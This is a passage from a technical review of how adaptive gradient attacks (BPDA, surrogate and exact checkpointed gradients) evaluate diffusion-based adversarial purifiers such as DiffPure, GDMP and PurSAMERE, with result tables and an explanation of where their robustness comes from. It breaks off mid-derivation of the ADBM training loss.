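Athalye and colleagues attacked PixelDefend with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real purifier forwards but replaces $J$ with the derivative of a simpler function, usually the identity, so the gradient doesn't reflect how the purifier responds to changes in its input. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why this works better on some purifiers than others. Blurring and JPEG compression barely change an image, so the identity is a fair approximation, but diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes even to clean images. Lee and Kim measured DiffPure's robust accuracy as 81.45% under BPDA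 and 46.84% under an attack whose gradients passed through a denoising process.

BPDA can also hide differences between defences. Lee and Kim tested GDMP, which pulls the image towards the input during denoising, with no guidance, with guidance that reduces the squared pixel error, and with guidance that increases SSIM, a measure of structural similarity.

| Guidance in GDMP | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, BPDA | Robust accuracy, gradients through the purifier |
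|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Pixel error | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| SSIM | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Under BPDA, guidance seemed to raise clean accuracy with almost no loss of robustness. Under the stronger attack, guidance turned out to have removed most of the robustness. Only the guidance changes in this comparison, so the result supports the explanation that staying faithful to an attacked input preserves the attack.

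Nie and colleagues computed gradients through DiffPure with the adjoint method. This method treats denoising as a continuous process and solves a second differential equation to carry the gradient back along the denoising path without storing intermediate results. The gradient is exact in theory, but a numerical solver takes finite steps, so the path it reconstructs may differ from the one the image took. Lee and Kim measured the effect on a deterministic version of DiffPure with only ten steps, few enough for ordinary backpropagation. Changing only how the gradients were computed, from the adjoint method to backpropagation, lowered robust accuracy from 70.47% to 35.96%.

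The full DiffPure process was too long for this, so they introduced a surrogate process. The attacker computes gradients through a coarser denoiser that starts at the same noise level but takes 20 steps instead of 100. Under the same PGD attack, robust accuracy fell from 74.38% with the adjoint method to 46.84% with the surrogate. The surrogate differs slightly from the actual purifier, and the attack weakens as the two diverge. Robust accuracy was 50.12% with ten surrogate steps and 62.93% with four.

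Checkpointing gives exact gradients for the real purifier. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, describe it as follows:

1. The attacker runs the purifier forwards and saves only the image and the random noise at each step.
2. Starting from the last step, the attacker reloads the saved image and noise and recomputes that one step with all its intermediate results.
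3. The attacker passes the gradient back through the step, discards the intermediate results and moves to the step before.

The graphics card holds only one step's intermediate results at a time, so its memory use does not grow with the number of purification steps. Recomputing these results roughly doubles the running time. On an energy-based purifier, ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory beyond 150 steps, while Du and colleagues could attack all 1,500.

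#### When exact gradients still mislead

Checkpointing is exact only if the recomputed steps match the original ones. Kassis and colleagues report errors in several earlier implementations. For example, a rounding mismatch in the time variable can make the backward pass evaluate the network at slightly wrong noise levels. In their test on one image, the error was over 90% of the gradient's size after 30 steps and about 100% after 100 steps. Another error affects purifiers with guidance, where the input influences every guided step directly. An implementation that follows only the main chain of images misses this influence.

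A correct gradient can also be uninformative. Each Langevin update in an energy-based purifier contains the gradient of the energy, so backpropagating through the update requires the energy's second derivative. The network in *Stochastic Security* is piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere. The exact gradient is therefore the same as the one from BPDA, and using checkpointing to compute it does not strengthen the attack.

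Du and colleagues therefore trained a version of the purifier with smooth activation functions. With predictions averaged over 50 purifications, its robust accuracy was 49.80% under BPDA and 6.08% under an exact-gradient attack. They compared the 6.08% with the 54.90% reported in *Stochastic Security*, but that figure is for the original model, which still scored about 53.5% when they retested it with BPDA. Because the two models are so similar, the smooth version's low score casts doubt on the original's robustness. A more direct test would be to try attacks generated on the smooth version against the original.

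Researchers still use tests that need less computation. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses BPDA with EOT because backpropagation through the denoising process is so demanding. Besides their stronger attacks, Nguyen and colleagues also used BPDA with EOT to compare NADD with older purifiers. BPDA can reveal a weak purifier, but a high score under it is poor evidence that a diffusion purifier is strong.

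### Successive estimates for DiffPure

The effect of better attacks is easiest to see in re-evaluations of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity limit of 8/255. DiffPure's original paper reported a robust accuracy of 71.29%. Chen and colleagues measured 53.52% in 2023 (*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*), Lee and Kim measured 51.13%, and Li and colleagues measured 45.83% in 2024 for *ADBM*.

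The systems tested varied. Nie and colleagues used two classifiers, WideResNet-28-10 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, and later researchers used one or both. The table lists results where the attacker's final image went through the purifier once.

| Evaluation | Classifier | Attack | Gradients | Test images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | 70-16 | AutoAttack | Adjoint | 512 | 71.29% |
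| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | 28-10 | AutoAttack | Adjoint | 512 | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | 70-16 | PGD, 200 steps, 20 runs per gradient | Surrogate | 512 | 51.13% |
| Lee and Kim | 28-10 | PGD, 200 steps, 20 runs per gradient | Surrogate | 512 | 46.84% |
| Kassis and colleagues | 28-10 | AutoAttack, 10 steps, 128 runs per gradient | Exact | 256 | 48.05% |
| Du and colleagues | 28-10 | PGD, 100 steps, 20 runs per gradient | Exact | 510 | 43.53% |

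Most of the fall came from replacing the adjoint method. The later differences are much smaller, and the choice of classifier alone changed Lee and Kim's result by more than four points. Li and colleagues themselves obtained 42.2% when they compared DiffPure with GDMP.

Sampling error also makes the later figures imprecise. With 512 test images and a true robust accuracy near 45%, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so estimates from two different subsets could easily differ by four or five points by chance. With 256 images, the standard error is 3.1 points. The series is strong evidence that DiffPure's robust accuracy is far below 71%, but the drop from 51.13% to 45.83% could be partly due to chance.

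Lee and Kim report a standard deviation of 1.44 points across the five runs behind their 46.84%. This figure covers the purifier's randomness on a fixed set of images, but not the error from choosing those images. Du and colleagues ran a test three times on the same 60 images. They obtained 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33% when they purified each attacked image once. Averaging over 50 purifications narrowed the range to 55.00% to 58.33%.

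Which attack works best is less settled than which gradients to use. Lee and Kim recommend PGD with EOT over AutoAttack. In their tests, the smaller classifier kept 46.84% accuracy under PGD with EOT and 63.60% under AutoAttack. Du and colleagues used exact gradients and found little difference between PGD and AutoAttack's version of it, with accuracies of 43.53% and 45.69%. AutoAttack may therefore have performed poorly against purifiers partly because of the gradients it was given.

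Attacks with better gradients also showed that combining defences can reduce robustness. Under Lee and Kim's PGD attack, one adversarially trained classifier scored 69.03% alone and 58.24% behind a diffusion purifier. Nie and colleagues had earlier found that DiffPure made such a classifier more robust.

### One purification, worst of N and majority vote

After the attack, an evaluator can score a random defence by any of three rules:

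- **One purification.** The attacked image goes through the purifier once, and the resulting label counts.
- **Worst of N.** The image goes through N times, and the defence fails if any of the N labels is wrong.
- **Majority vote.** The image goes through N times, and the defence fails only if the most common label is wrong.

The rules can give very different results for the same attack. Suppose the classifier mislabels an attacked image with probability $q$ on each independent run. The worst-of-ten rule then counts a failure with probability $1-(1-q)^{10}$. For the majority vote, the table gives the probability that at least six of the ten labels are wrong.

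| Chance of a wrong label on one run | Failure, worst of ten | Failure, majority of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40.1% | below 0.1% |
| 20% | 89.3% | 0.6% |
| 40% | 99.4% | 16.6% |
| 60% | above 99.9% | 63.3% |

Voting protects an image when the attack succeeds on fewer than half of the runs, but makes failure more certain when the attack succeeds on more than half. This may explain why averaging over 50 runs did not help DiffPure against Du and colleagues' l-infinity attack, where robust accuracy fell from 43.53% to 41.76%. Averaging did help against their weaker l2 attack with a limit of 0.5, raising robust accuracy from 70.00% to 77.65%.

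Kassis and colleagues applied the worst-of-N and majority rules with exact gradients and up to 100 steps of AutoAttack. They used the usual l-infinity limits and 256 images from each dataset, with ten purifications on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet.

| Dataset, purifier and classifier | Clean accuracy, one purification | Robust accuracy, worst of N | Robust accuracy, majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DiffPure, WideResNet-70-16 | 89.06% | 17.19% | 39.45% |
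| CIFAR-10, GDMP, WideResNet-70-16 | 91.80% | 7.03% | 16.80% |
| ImageNet, DiffPure, WideResNet-50-2 | 74.22% | 12.11% | 29.69% |
| ImageNet, DiffPure, DeiT-S | 73.63% | 21.09% | 32.81% |
| ImageNet, GDMP, DeiT-S | 69.14% | 20.70% | 32.83% |

For DiffPure on CIFAR-10, the majority figure is close to the 41.76% that Du and colleagues obtained with another classifier and a different way of combining runs. The 17.19% is much lower mainly because the scoring rule is stricter, so it does not belong in the series that began at 71.29%. On ImageNet, Du and colleagues found 34% for DiffPure with WideResNet-50-2, averaged over 50 purifications. They used only 100 images, so this result is compatible with the 29.69% in the table.

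The low-frequency attack of Kassis and colleagues, which limits perceptual change instead of the perturbation's norm, reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet, even with majority voting.

MimicDiffusion, a purifier from 2024, had the largest fall in robust accuracy. It generates a new image from pure noise and uses the attacked image only as guidance. The gradient with respect to the input therefore passes only through the guidance, and computing it requires second derivatives that standard software leaves out by default. Kassis and colleagues conclude that the original test did not compute meaningful gradients. With the missing terms restored, robust accuracy with WideResNet-28-10 fell from 92.67% to 2.73% when an image counted as correct only if all 128 of its purifications were classified correctly. Under a majority vote, which is fairer to the defence,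 it was 25.78%, so most of the reported robustness still came from the faulty test.

### Do repeated attempts count?

*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced worst-of-N scoring to model an attacker who resubmits the same image, for example at a login check. Its limit of ten attempts assumes that the system then blocks the attacker. Kassis and colleagues point out that spam and phishing filters often keep no record of attempts, so an attacker can retry indefinitely. Even a small failure rate per run then eventually lets the image through, and ten attempts may be too few. But if a system accepts only one attempt, or a failed attempt has serious consequences for the attacker, worst-of-ten scoring overstates the danger.

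A defender can also classify several purified copies of an image and take a majority vote. On CIFAR-10, purifying ten copies together took 6.54 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 5.29 seconds for a single copy. The majority score is the relevant one for a defender who votes, as long as the attacker cannot resubmit the image for a new vote.

The worst-of-N figures also lack a matching clean baseline. Kassis and colleagues report clean accuracy for one purification, but an unaltered image purified ten times also has ten chances to be misclassified. If DiffPure's 11% clean error rate applied independently to every image and run, only about 31% of unaltered images would be classified correctly in all ten runs. The real baseline is probably much higher, because a vote over ten runs raises clean accuracy by only two points, which suggests that most errors recur on the same images. Without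 measuring this baseline, we cannot tell how much of the fall to 17.19% is due to the attack.

The attacker can also get more than ten chances. Kassis and colleagues check at every attack step whether the defence has failed and stop as soon as it has, so an image may be purified hundreds of times before it counts as robust. Du and colleagues argue that this can overestimate an attack, because the first failure may be due to chance. They save the attacked images and purify them again. When they did this for an earlier attack, DiffAttack, DiffPure scored 55.49% with one purification and 61.57% with 50, while the DiffAttack paper had reported 46.88%.

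One comparison in *DiffBreak* is similarly hard to interpret because the paper gives the same two figures, 35.16% for DiffPure and 8.59% for GDMP, for different tests. One test used a single purification with the larger classifier. The other counted the defence as failing if any of 20 purifications of the final image failed. The match could be a coincidence, but one set of figures may be mislabelled. The 48.05% for the smaller classifier is a clearer single-purification result.

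### The dispute over DiffHammer

*DiffHammer* assumes that the purifier's random paths fall into two groups, one easier to attack than the other, and that gradients from the harder group mislead the attacker. Its attack therefore concentrates on the easier paths. *DiffHammer* reports 22.66% robust accuracy for DiffPure when each input is scored by the worst of ten purifications, compared with 36.91% under an ordinary PGD attack.

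Kassis and colleagues examined the published code and dispute the gradients behind both figures. They report that the code ran the purifier with small steps but computed gradients as if the steps were twice as large, while still using the images from the small steps. When they tested this mismatch, the error was about as large as the gradient itself. With their gradients, the DiffHammer attack reduced DiffPure to 10.16% and the standard attack reduced it to 17.19%.

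Kassis and colleagues conclude that DiffHammer's special treatment of paths gives no advantage. The majority scores support this. For DiffPure, the two attacks scored 38.28% and 39.45%, a difference of three images. For GDMP, the standard attack was clearly stronger, leaving a score of 16.80% compared with 25.39% for DiffHammer. But under the worst-of-ten rule, for which DiffHammer was designed, it broke 18 more of the 256 DiffPure images than the standard attack, a gap of seven points. They attribute small differences in this range to chance, though this gap is more than twice its standard error. The result suggests that DiffHammer may still help an attacker who needs only one success, even if its original gradients were wrong.

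Under single-purification scoring, the case for exact gradients over good approximations is also weaker than *DiffBreak* suggests. The paper lists robust accuracy under Lee and Kim's surrogate attack as 48.28%, which is their mean plus one standard deviation. The mean itself is 46.84%, slightly lower than the 48.05% from exact gradients, although the exact-gradient attack took only 10 steps instead of 200. A direct comparison by majority vote favours exact gradients, with 39.45% robust accuracy against 43.75% for the surrogate.

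### What the theorem about the score model establishes

Kassis and colleagues present a theorem stating that an adaptive attack optimises the entire denoising process and shifts its output towards images that the classifier gets wrong. They describe this as targeting the score network instead of the classifier. Their theorem challenges the view that the denoiser returns an attacked image to the distribution of natural images, where the attack no longer works, which supporters of diffusion purification often argue.

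The proof starts from the average probability that the classifier assigns to wrong labels after purification. Let $M_y$ be its probability for the true label $y$. If the functions are smooth enough to exchange the gradient and the average, then

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb E_\omega\big[1-M_y(T(x,\omega))\big]=-\,\mathbb E_\omega\big[\nabla_x M_y(T(x,\omega))\big].$$

EOT estimates the right-hand side by averaging over runs. Following it therefore changes the input in a direction that makes wrong labels more likely on average across the purifier's random outputs. The attacker can influence those outputs without having to defeat each random path separately.

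The result is less specific to diffusion than its wording suggests. The same equation would hold for a smooth random blur. The subscript on the score network's parameters in the theorem is meant to show that the network's behaviour depends on the input, but this is true of any network, and the attack never alters the parameters. The classifier also remains a target, because its gradient is a factor in $\nabla_x M_y(T(x,\omega))$ by the chain rule.

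The theorem also does not establish how far an attacker can shift the output within a limit such as 8/255. A purifier whose output changed only slightly with its input would satisfy the same equation and could still be robust. Nor does the theorem imply that the shifted outputs are unnatural, since they could be realistic images of another class or realistic images that the classifier mislabels. The theorem gives a reason to use exact gradients, but the evidence that DiffPure is weak comes from the attacks.

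## Where the robustness of diffusion purification comes from

Under the stronger attacks described above, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier behind DiffPure still labels a little under half of the attacked images correctly, while the same classifier without a purifier gets almost none right. Experiments support a role for both randomness, which could keep the attacker from finding an effective change, and compression, in which the purifier sends all inputs near an image to almost the same output. They count against the explanation that the purifier returns the attacked image to its clean original.

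### Purified images end up farther from the original

Liu and Wei (2025), in *How Do Diffusion Models Improve Adversarial Robustness?*, attacked CIFAR-10 images with an l-infinity limit of 8/255, purified them with a DDPM model and measured their average l2 distance from the clean originals, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The attack moved the images 1.08 from the originals. Adding noise for 100 steps increased the distance to 8.98, and denoising reduced it to 3.65. Denoising therefore removed much of the added noise, but the purified images were still more than three times as far from the originals as the attacked images were.

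The added noise is not the only cause, because the distance still rose from 1.149 to 3.078 when Liu and Wei skipped it and ran only the reverse process. DDIM sampling gave a similar result. Structural similarity (SSIM) to the original fell from about 0.965 to between 0.796 and 0.869, depending on the sampler. On ImageNet, the largest change to any single value was about 26 times as large after purification as before.

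Purification also moves images further from the originals when the perturbation is random rather than adversarial. Uniform noise with a limit of 8/255 moved images by 1.00, and purification increased this distance to 3.60, almost the same as for attacked images. Purification brought images closer to the originals only when the noise was much larger. The distance fell slightly, from 4.02 to 3.82, with a limit of 32/255, and from 16.05 to 9.31 with a limit of 128/255.

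So the purifier changes an image by about the same amount whether or not someone has attacked it. This is expected of a model that replaces lost detail with plausible new detail, as sampling from a posterior does. The purified image's large distance from the original rules out the simple explanation that purification makes a harmful change small enough to be harmless, though it does not show that the attack has survived.

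### How much the random draws matter

To separate the influence of the input from that of the random draws, Liu and Wei took 50 images, made 50 slightly altered copies of each and purified every copy with 50 different random seeds, 125,000 purifications in all. If $f(x,\xi)$ is the output for input $x$ and random draws $\xi$, its variance splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}[f]=\mathbb E_\xi\big[\mathrm{Var}_x f(x,\xi)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_\xi\big[\mathbb E_x f(x,\xi)\big].$$

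The left-hand term of the sum is the variation due to the altered inputs, and the right-hand term is the variation due to the purifier's randomness. The second term was about 170 times as large. With one input and many seeds, the outputs were on average 3.28 from their centre. With one seed and many altered inputs, the average distance was only 0.24, although the inputs had been spread over a distance of 1.00.

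For an attacker who does not know the seed, the purifier's output therefore varies at random by much more than the attack can change it. Liu and Wei measured the effect by using the same seeds during the attack and the test. They ran 40-step PGD with full gradients on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. With fresh random draws, robust accuracy was 71.9%, or 59.3% when the attack averaged its gradients over 15 runs (EOT). With the draws fixed and known, robust accuracy was 23.7%. Clean accuracy stayed at about 86%, so fixing the draws had not damaged the purifier.

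The attacks were also specific to the draws they were made for. When Liu and Wei created an attack for one set of draws and tested it on another, robust accuracy was 77.4%. Perturbations found for different draws had an average correlation of only 0.08. Averaging over many runs raised the correlation with the best attack on a particular draw only to 0.17.

On ImageNet, fixing the random draws lowered robust accuracy from 63.7% to 29.5% under a perturbation limit of 4/255. Full gradients required too much computation, so Liu and Wei used the weaker BPDA attack. True robust accuracy with known draws is therefore probably below 29.5%.

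#### Forward noise and reverse noise

Liu and colleagues independently ran a version of this test in which they revealed only a DDPM purifier's forward noise, only its reverse noise, or both to an attacker who used 20-step PGD on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images.

| Noise known to the attacker | Robust accuracy, DDPM purifier |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| Forward noise only | 45.41% |
| Reverse noise only | 35.25% |
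| Forward and reverse noise | 16.80% |

Revealing the forward noise to the attacker lowered robustness by only two points, because the denoising steps still contained 100 fresh random draws. Revealing the reverse noise lowered it by 12 points. Revealing both lowered it by 30, more than twice the sum of the separate losses, so each source of noise can partly compensate for the loss of the other. The DDIM purifier, whose only randomness is the forward noise, lost almost all of its robustness once the attacker knew that noise.

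Liu and colleagues conclude that diffusion purifiers mainly use randomness to evade the most effective attack directions, and are poor at removing adversarial changes. They see this as a challenge to the idea that Gaussian noise washes out the attack. The theorem that Nie and colleagues offered for that idea compares distributions averaged over the noise, so it does not cover a change fitted to one particular draw of the noise. Liu and colleagues' experiment is therefore compatible with the theorem, and shows that the protection depends on the attacker not knowing the noise.

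The two groups' figures for fully known noise, 23.7% and 16.80%, are reasonably close. Liu and Wei's attack took more but much smaller steps, which may explain part of the difference. The amount of robustness credited to randomness also depends on the attack used for comparison. When Liu and colleagues increased their ordinary attack to 200 steps with 20 runs per gradient, robust accuracy with unknown noise fell from 47.27% to 41.02%. This narrows the gap between unknown and known noise to 24 points, although a longer attack might also lower the figure for known noise.

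In another experiment, they added randomness by inserting extra noisy correction steps into DiffPure's denoising. Robust accuracy under l-infinity attack rose from 55.96% to 59.77%, while clean accuracy fell from 89.26% to 85.25%. The gain fits their account, but extra randomness also makes an attack with ten runs per gradient less accurate, so some of the gain might disappear under an attack that used more compute.

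#### Must a defender reveal the random draws?

Defenders can reply that the usual white-box standard does not require them to disclose the noise. An attacker could know the random draws if the system used a predictable seed, as Liu and colleagues note, but a competent defender can avoid using one. The figures for known noise are therefore evidence about the mechanism behind the robustness, but they do not predict the accuracy of a deployed purifier that keeps its draws secret.

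If the randomness in diffusion purification only hid a weakness common to all draws of noise, an attacker with good gradients should be able to exploit it. Liu and colleagues gave the attacker 128 known draws and averaged the attack direction over all of them. The classifier's loss rose much less than under an attack on one known draw, which suggests that the draws have different weaknesses. However, they measured loss rather than accuracy and used a single-step attack on 128 images, so a longer attack might still find a change that works against most of the draws.

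The reply is also limited because each prediction uses one random draw, and for that draw the classifier's loss rises steeply in some direction. Adversarial training tends to flatten the loss in every direction, so its protection does not depend on keeping anything secret. A random purifier could get closer to a flat loss by averaging predictions over many draws, since the loss may be smooth for the average even if it is not for each draw.

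### Compression of nearby inputs

Robust accuracy with known noise is low but well above zero, and randomness cannot account for what remains. Liu and Wei attribute it to the compression they had observed with a fixed seed. For small changes $\delta$, the purifier behaves approximately like a linear map,

$$f_\xi(x_0+\delta)\approx f_\xi(x_0)+J\delta,$$

where $f_\xi(x_0)$ is the purified version of the clean image and $J$ describes how the output responds to each part of the input. They define the compression rate as

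$$\alpha=\frac{\|f_\xi(x)-f_\xi(x_0)\|}{\|x-x_0\|}.$$

At a rate of 0.2, two inputs a distance of 1 apart give outputs 0.2 apart. If the purifier keeps $f_\xi(x_0)$ in the right class and maps inputs near $x_0$ close to it, fewer of those outputs should cross a class boundary, even if they are not near the clean image.

Liu and Wei estimated the rate by adding uniform random noise to clean images, which requires no gradients. They compared the estimate with robust accuracy under attacks that knew the purifier's random draws. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for different noise levels.

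| Diffusion steps | Compression rate, DDPM | Robust accuracy, DDPM | Compression rate, reverse only | Robust accuracy, reverse only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.1% | 0.461 | 0.6% |
| 50 | 0.299 | 8.6% | 0.248 | 18.5% |
| 100 | 0.231 | 23.7% | 0.195 | 34.9% |
| 150 | 0.201 | 35.3% | 0.177 | 43.0% |
| 200 | 0.187 | 39.5% | 0.174 | 46.5% |
| 300 | 0.185 | 40.2% | 0.200 | 42.6% |

Robust accuracy is higher at lower rates in both samplers. Noise level could explain that pattern, so the match between samplers is stronger evidence. DDPM with 150 steps and the reverse-only sampler with 100 have nearly the same rate (about 0.20) and robust accuracy (about 35%). A single S-shaped curve fits the results well, and extending it to a rate of zero gives roughly the purifier's clean accuracy.

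The reverse-only sampler compresses less at 300 steps than at 200, and its robust accuracy falls from 46.5% to 42.6%. This drop supports the theory, but 42.6% is too high to fit the curve, since a compression rate of 0.195 gave only 34.9% at 100 steps. Liu and Wei suspect that inaccurate gradients over such a long process weakened the attack.

Strong compression is useful only if the purified clean image keeps its label. Clean accuracy fell steadily as Liu and Wei added steps, because the purifier moved more images into the wrong class. With its random draws fixed, a purifier that ignored its input would have a compression rate of zero but be useless. Liu and Wei therefore propose judging a purifier by both its compression rate and its clean accuracy.

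#### What happens to the attack itself

Liu and Wei interpret compression as lowering the limit on the attacker's perturbation, so that a rate of 0.231 turns a limit of 8/255 into about 1.8/255. When they attacked the classifier alone with correspondingly small limits, they obtained a curve with a similar range but a somewhat different shape. However, their own measurements show that the purifier shrinks attacks far less than it shrinks random noise.

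| Sampler, 100 steps | Rate for random noise | Rate for failed attacks | Rate for successful attacks | Robust accuracy, known noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse only | 0.195 | 0.738 | 0.864 | 34.9% |
| DDPM | 0.231 | 0.798 | 0.989 | 23.7% |
| DDIM | 0.281 | 0.717 | 0.815 | 10.9% |

The DDPM purifier barely shrinks a successful attack. DDIM shrinks attacks the most of the three samplers but is the least robust, so how much a sampler shrinks attacks does not predict its robustness, although how much it shrinks random noise on average does.

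The purifier compresses some directions much more than others, which helps to explain this. In the 50 samples Liu and Wei examined, more than 90% of the singular values of $J$, which measure stretching along separate directions, were below 0.25. Only 1.3% were above 1, or about 40 of the 3,072 directions in a CIFAR-10 image. An attacker can search for those few directions, while random noise falls mostly on the others. Compression may therefore protect the classifier by leaving fewer directions open to attack, rather than by shrinking every attack in proportion. The evidence for any such mechanism is still a correlation across related samplers on one dataset.

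#### Maps of the purifier's response

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, a study from July 2026, looked for a return to the original in a different way. It mapped how the output of several purifiers responds at each pixel when the input changes. For random purifiers, each output was the average of ten runs. The procedure added five random patterns, which raised or lowered every input value by 16/255, and compared each new output with the output for the unaltered image. It then sorted every location into one of three groups:

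- **Purified:** the output stayed within 2/255 of its original value for all five patterns.
- **Smooth:** the output changed by more than 2/255 and always in the same direction, even though the patterns had both raised and lowered the input there.
- **Sensitive:** the output did anything else, so it still depended on the particular pattern.

The study's maps show few purified locations and many smooth ones, but the study does not report what share of locations fell into each group. It concludes that purifiers rarely restore the original response and more often redirect different changes to the same output. This agrees with Liu and Wei's finding that nearby inputs converge on a point other than the clean image.

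For diffusion purifiers, some of the smooth locations may be artefacts of the averaging. Liu and Wei's variances imply that one purified value on CIFAR-10 varies by about 15 brightness steps between random draws, so an average of ten runs still varies by nearly five. The procedure subtracts the same baseline average from all five outputs, so an error in that baseline shifts all five differences in the same direction and can look like a smooth response. The maps use larger images, on which the variation may differ, but the threshold is only two brightness steps, so small errors can affect the result. Deterministic purifiers such as JPEG compression do not have this problem.

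### FID does not identify the more robust purifier

Liu and Wei also found that purification lowered the FID between the attacked images and the clean ones. As a set, the purified images looked more like clean images, even though each had moved farther from its own original.

DDIM lowered FID the most of the three samplers, so its output was the most realistic by this measure, but it was also the least robust. When the attacker knew the noise, its robust accuracy was 10.9%, compared with 23.7% for DDPM and 34.9% for the reverse-only sampler. The comparison covers only three samplers, and Liu and Wei calculated FID with fewer features than standard because they had few attacked images. But DDPM was also more robust than DDIM in the tests by Liu and colleagues, where the attacker did not know the noise, with a robust accuracy of 47.27% compared with 42.19%.

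Liu and colleagues also found that changing the model itself can worsen FID while improving robustness. After they retrained a DDPM on attacked images, the FID of the images it generated from scratch worsened from 3.2 to 5.2, while its robust accuracy as a purifier rose from 47.27% to 51.46%. A cruder version of the training worsened FID to 13.6 and raised robust accuracy to 52.64%.

These results arise because robustness depends on how a single output changes when its input changes. FID cannot measure this because it pools the images. The compression rate measures it directly and is about as easy to compute as FID.

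### PurSAMERE, a purifier without randomness

Randomness may provide much of a diffusion purifier's protection, so Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026) designed a deterministic purifier in *PurSAMERE*. They argue that a purifier is effective only if it also withstands an attacker who knows every random draw. They concede that this setting may be less practical, but value it because it gives a lower bound on accuracy and removes the need to average attack gradients.

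Their method searches near the input for an image that a denoiser would leave almost unchanged. It adds noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to a candidate image $x$, estimates the clean image by the posterior mean, and measures how far this estimate is from $x$. The average over the noise is the expected reconstruction error,

$$R(x;\sigma)=\mathbb E_n\left[\frac{\|D_\sigma(x+\sigma n)-x\|_2^2}{\sigma^2}\right],$$

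where $n$ is standard Gaussian noise and $D_\sigma$ gives the posterior mean for a noisy image.

For small $\sigma$ and an image of $d$ values, Hoang and colleagues show that

$$R(x;\sigma)= d+\sigma^2\|s(x)\|_2^2+2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla s(x)+O(\sigma^3),$$

where $s$ is the gradient of the log-probability. The squared term is smallest where the log-probability is flat, which includes peaks, valleys and saddle points. The trace term is negative where the log-probability curves downwards, as it does at a peak. Minimising their sum therefore favours peaks, where the classifier should be more reliable.

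A learned score network can create false minima. PurSAMERE tries to avoid narrow ones by minimising the worst error in a small region around the candidate, a technique called sharpness-aware minimisation. Starting from the attacked image, it works through 232 noise levels, from high to low, and at each level does the following:

1. It moves the candidate a distance of 1.5 in the direction that increases the error most.
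2. It computes the gradient of the error at this worse point.
3. It returns to the candidate and uses that gradient to reduce the error.
4. It pulls the result back if it is farther from the input than a chosen purification radius.

Each error estimate averages four noise samples with fixed seeds, so the same input always gives the same output. The process computes two gradients at each of 232 levels, which takes $232\times2\times4=1{,}856$ network evaluations with backpropagation for each image.

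The purification radius controls how faithful the output must be. Hoang and colleagues tested three radii on CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity limit of 8/255, using a 20-step attack with access to the seeds.

| Purification radius (l2) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.18% | 48.17% |
| 2.5 | 88.45% | 63.35% |
| 3 | 85.68% | 69.08% |

Allowing larger changes raised robust accuracy by 21 points and lowered clean accuracy by less than six, possibly because a small radius can leave the nearest peak out of reach. The output then stops at the edge of a region centred on the attacked image, so it moves when the attacker moves the input. If a peak is within reach, many nearby inputs can end at the same one, which would be strong compression. Hoang and colleagues do not measure the compression rate, so this explanation is a conjecture.

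Hoang and colleagues compare their 69.08% with the results of Liu and colleagues for known noise, which were 16.80% for DDPM, 4.98% for DDIM and 39.16% for DDIM after training on attacked images. Liu and colleagues used a stronger attack, which computed exact gradients through the purifier. Hoang and colleagues used BPDA, which had also made DiffPure look far more robust than it was.

PurSAMERE kept 67.9% robust accuracy on 1,000 images under a longer BPDA attack of 200 steps, but more steps do not correct a misleading gradient. Hoang and colleagues say the purifier is hard to differentiate because it runs an iterative search and clips its results. But checkpointing has worked on a purifier with 1,500 steps, so a stronger test of PurSAMERE's 232 levels looks feasible. Hoang and colleagues also trained their classifier on both original and purified images, an advantage the other purifiers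 in the comparison lacked. The experiments do not show how much of the gain comes from this training and how much from the search for peaks.

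## Training a diffusion model to purify

DiffPure and most of its variants use diffusion models trained only on clean images mixed with Gaussian noise. These models are not trained to remove attacks, and much of their protection comes from randomness. In 2024, several groups began training purifiers on attacked images so that they would remove more of the attack itself. For a diffusion model, this requires only a small change to the loss. The change makes the model a somewhat worse image generator, and the gain in robustness depends heavily on how the training attacks are made.

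### The ADBM loss

Li and colleagues call their method the Adversarial Diffusion Bridge Model (ADBM). During training, they add an adversarial change $\epsilon_a$ to the clean image $x_0$ before adding noise, so the noisy image at step $t$ is

$$x_t^a=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,(x_0+\epsilon_a)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon .$$

If purification starts at step $T$, denoising should lead from the noisy attacked image $x_T^a$ to the clean image $x_0$. Li and colleagues therefore define a path that gradually drops the attack,

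$$x_t^d=x_t^a-k_t\,\epsilon_a,\qquad k_0=1,\quad k_T=0 .$$

At step $T$ the path coincides with the noisy attacked image. At step 0 it subtracts the whole attack and leaves $x_0$.

The values of $k_t$ in between follow from what the purifier knows. It receives only the attacked image and cannot tell which part of it is the attack, so the rule for one denoising step must not contain $\epsilon_a$. Bayes' rule gives the distribution of $x_{t-1}^d$ for a given $x_t^d$ and $x_0$, and setting the terms with $\epsilon_a$ to zero links each $k_t$ to the one before it. The link is simplest in terms of the amount of attack still in the image, $c_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}-k_t$:

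$$\frac{c_t\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}{1-\bar\alpha_t}=\frac{c_{t-1}\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}}{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}} .$$

This ratio is therefore the same at every step. At step $T$, $k_T=0$ makes it $\bar\alpha_T/(1-\bar\alpha_T)$, which gives

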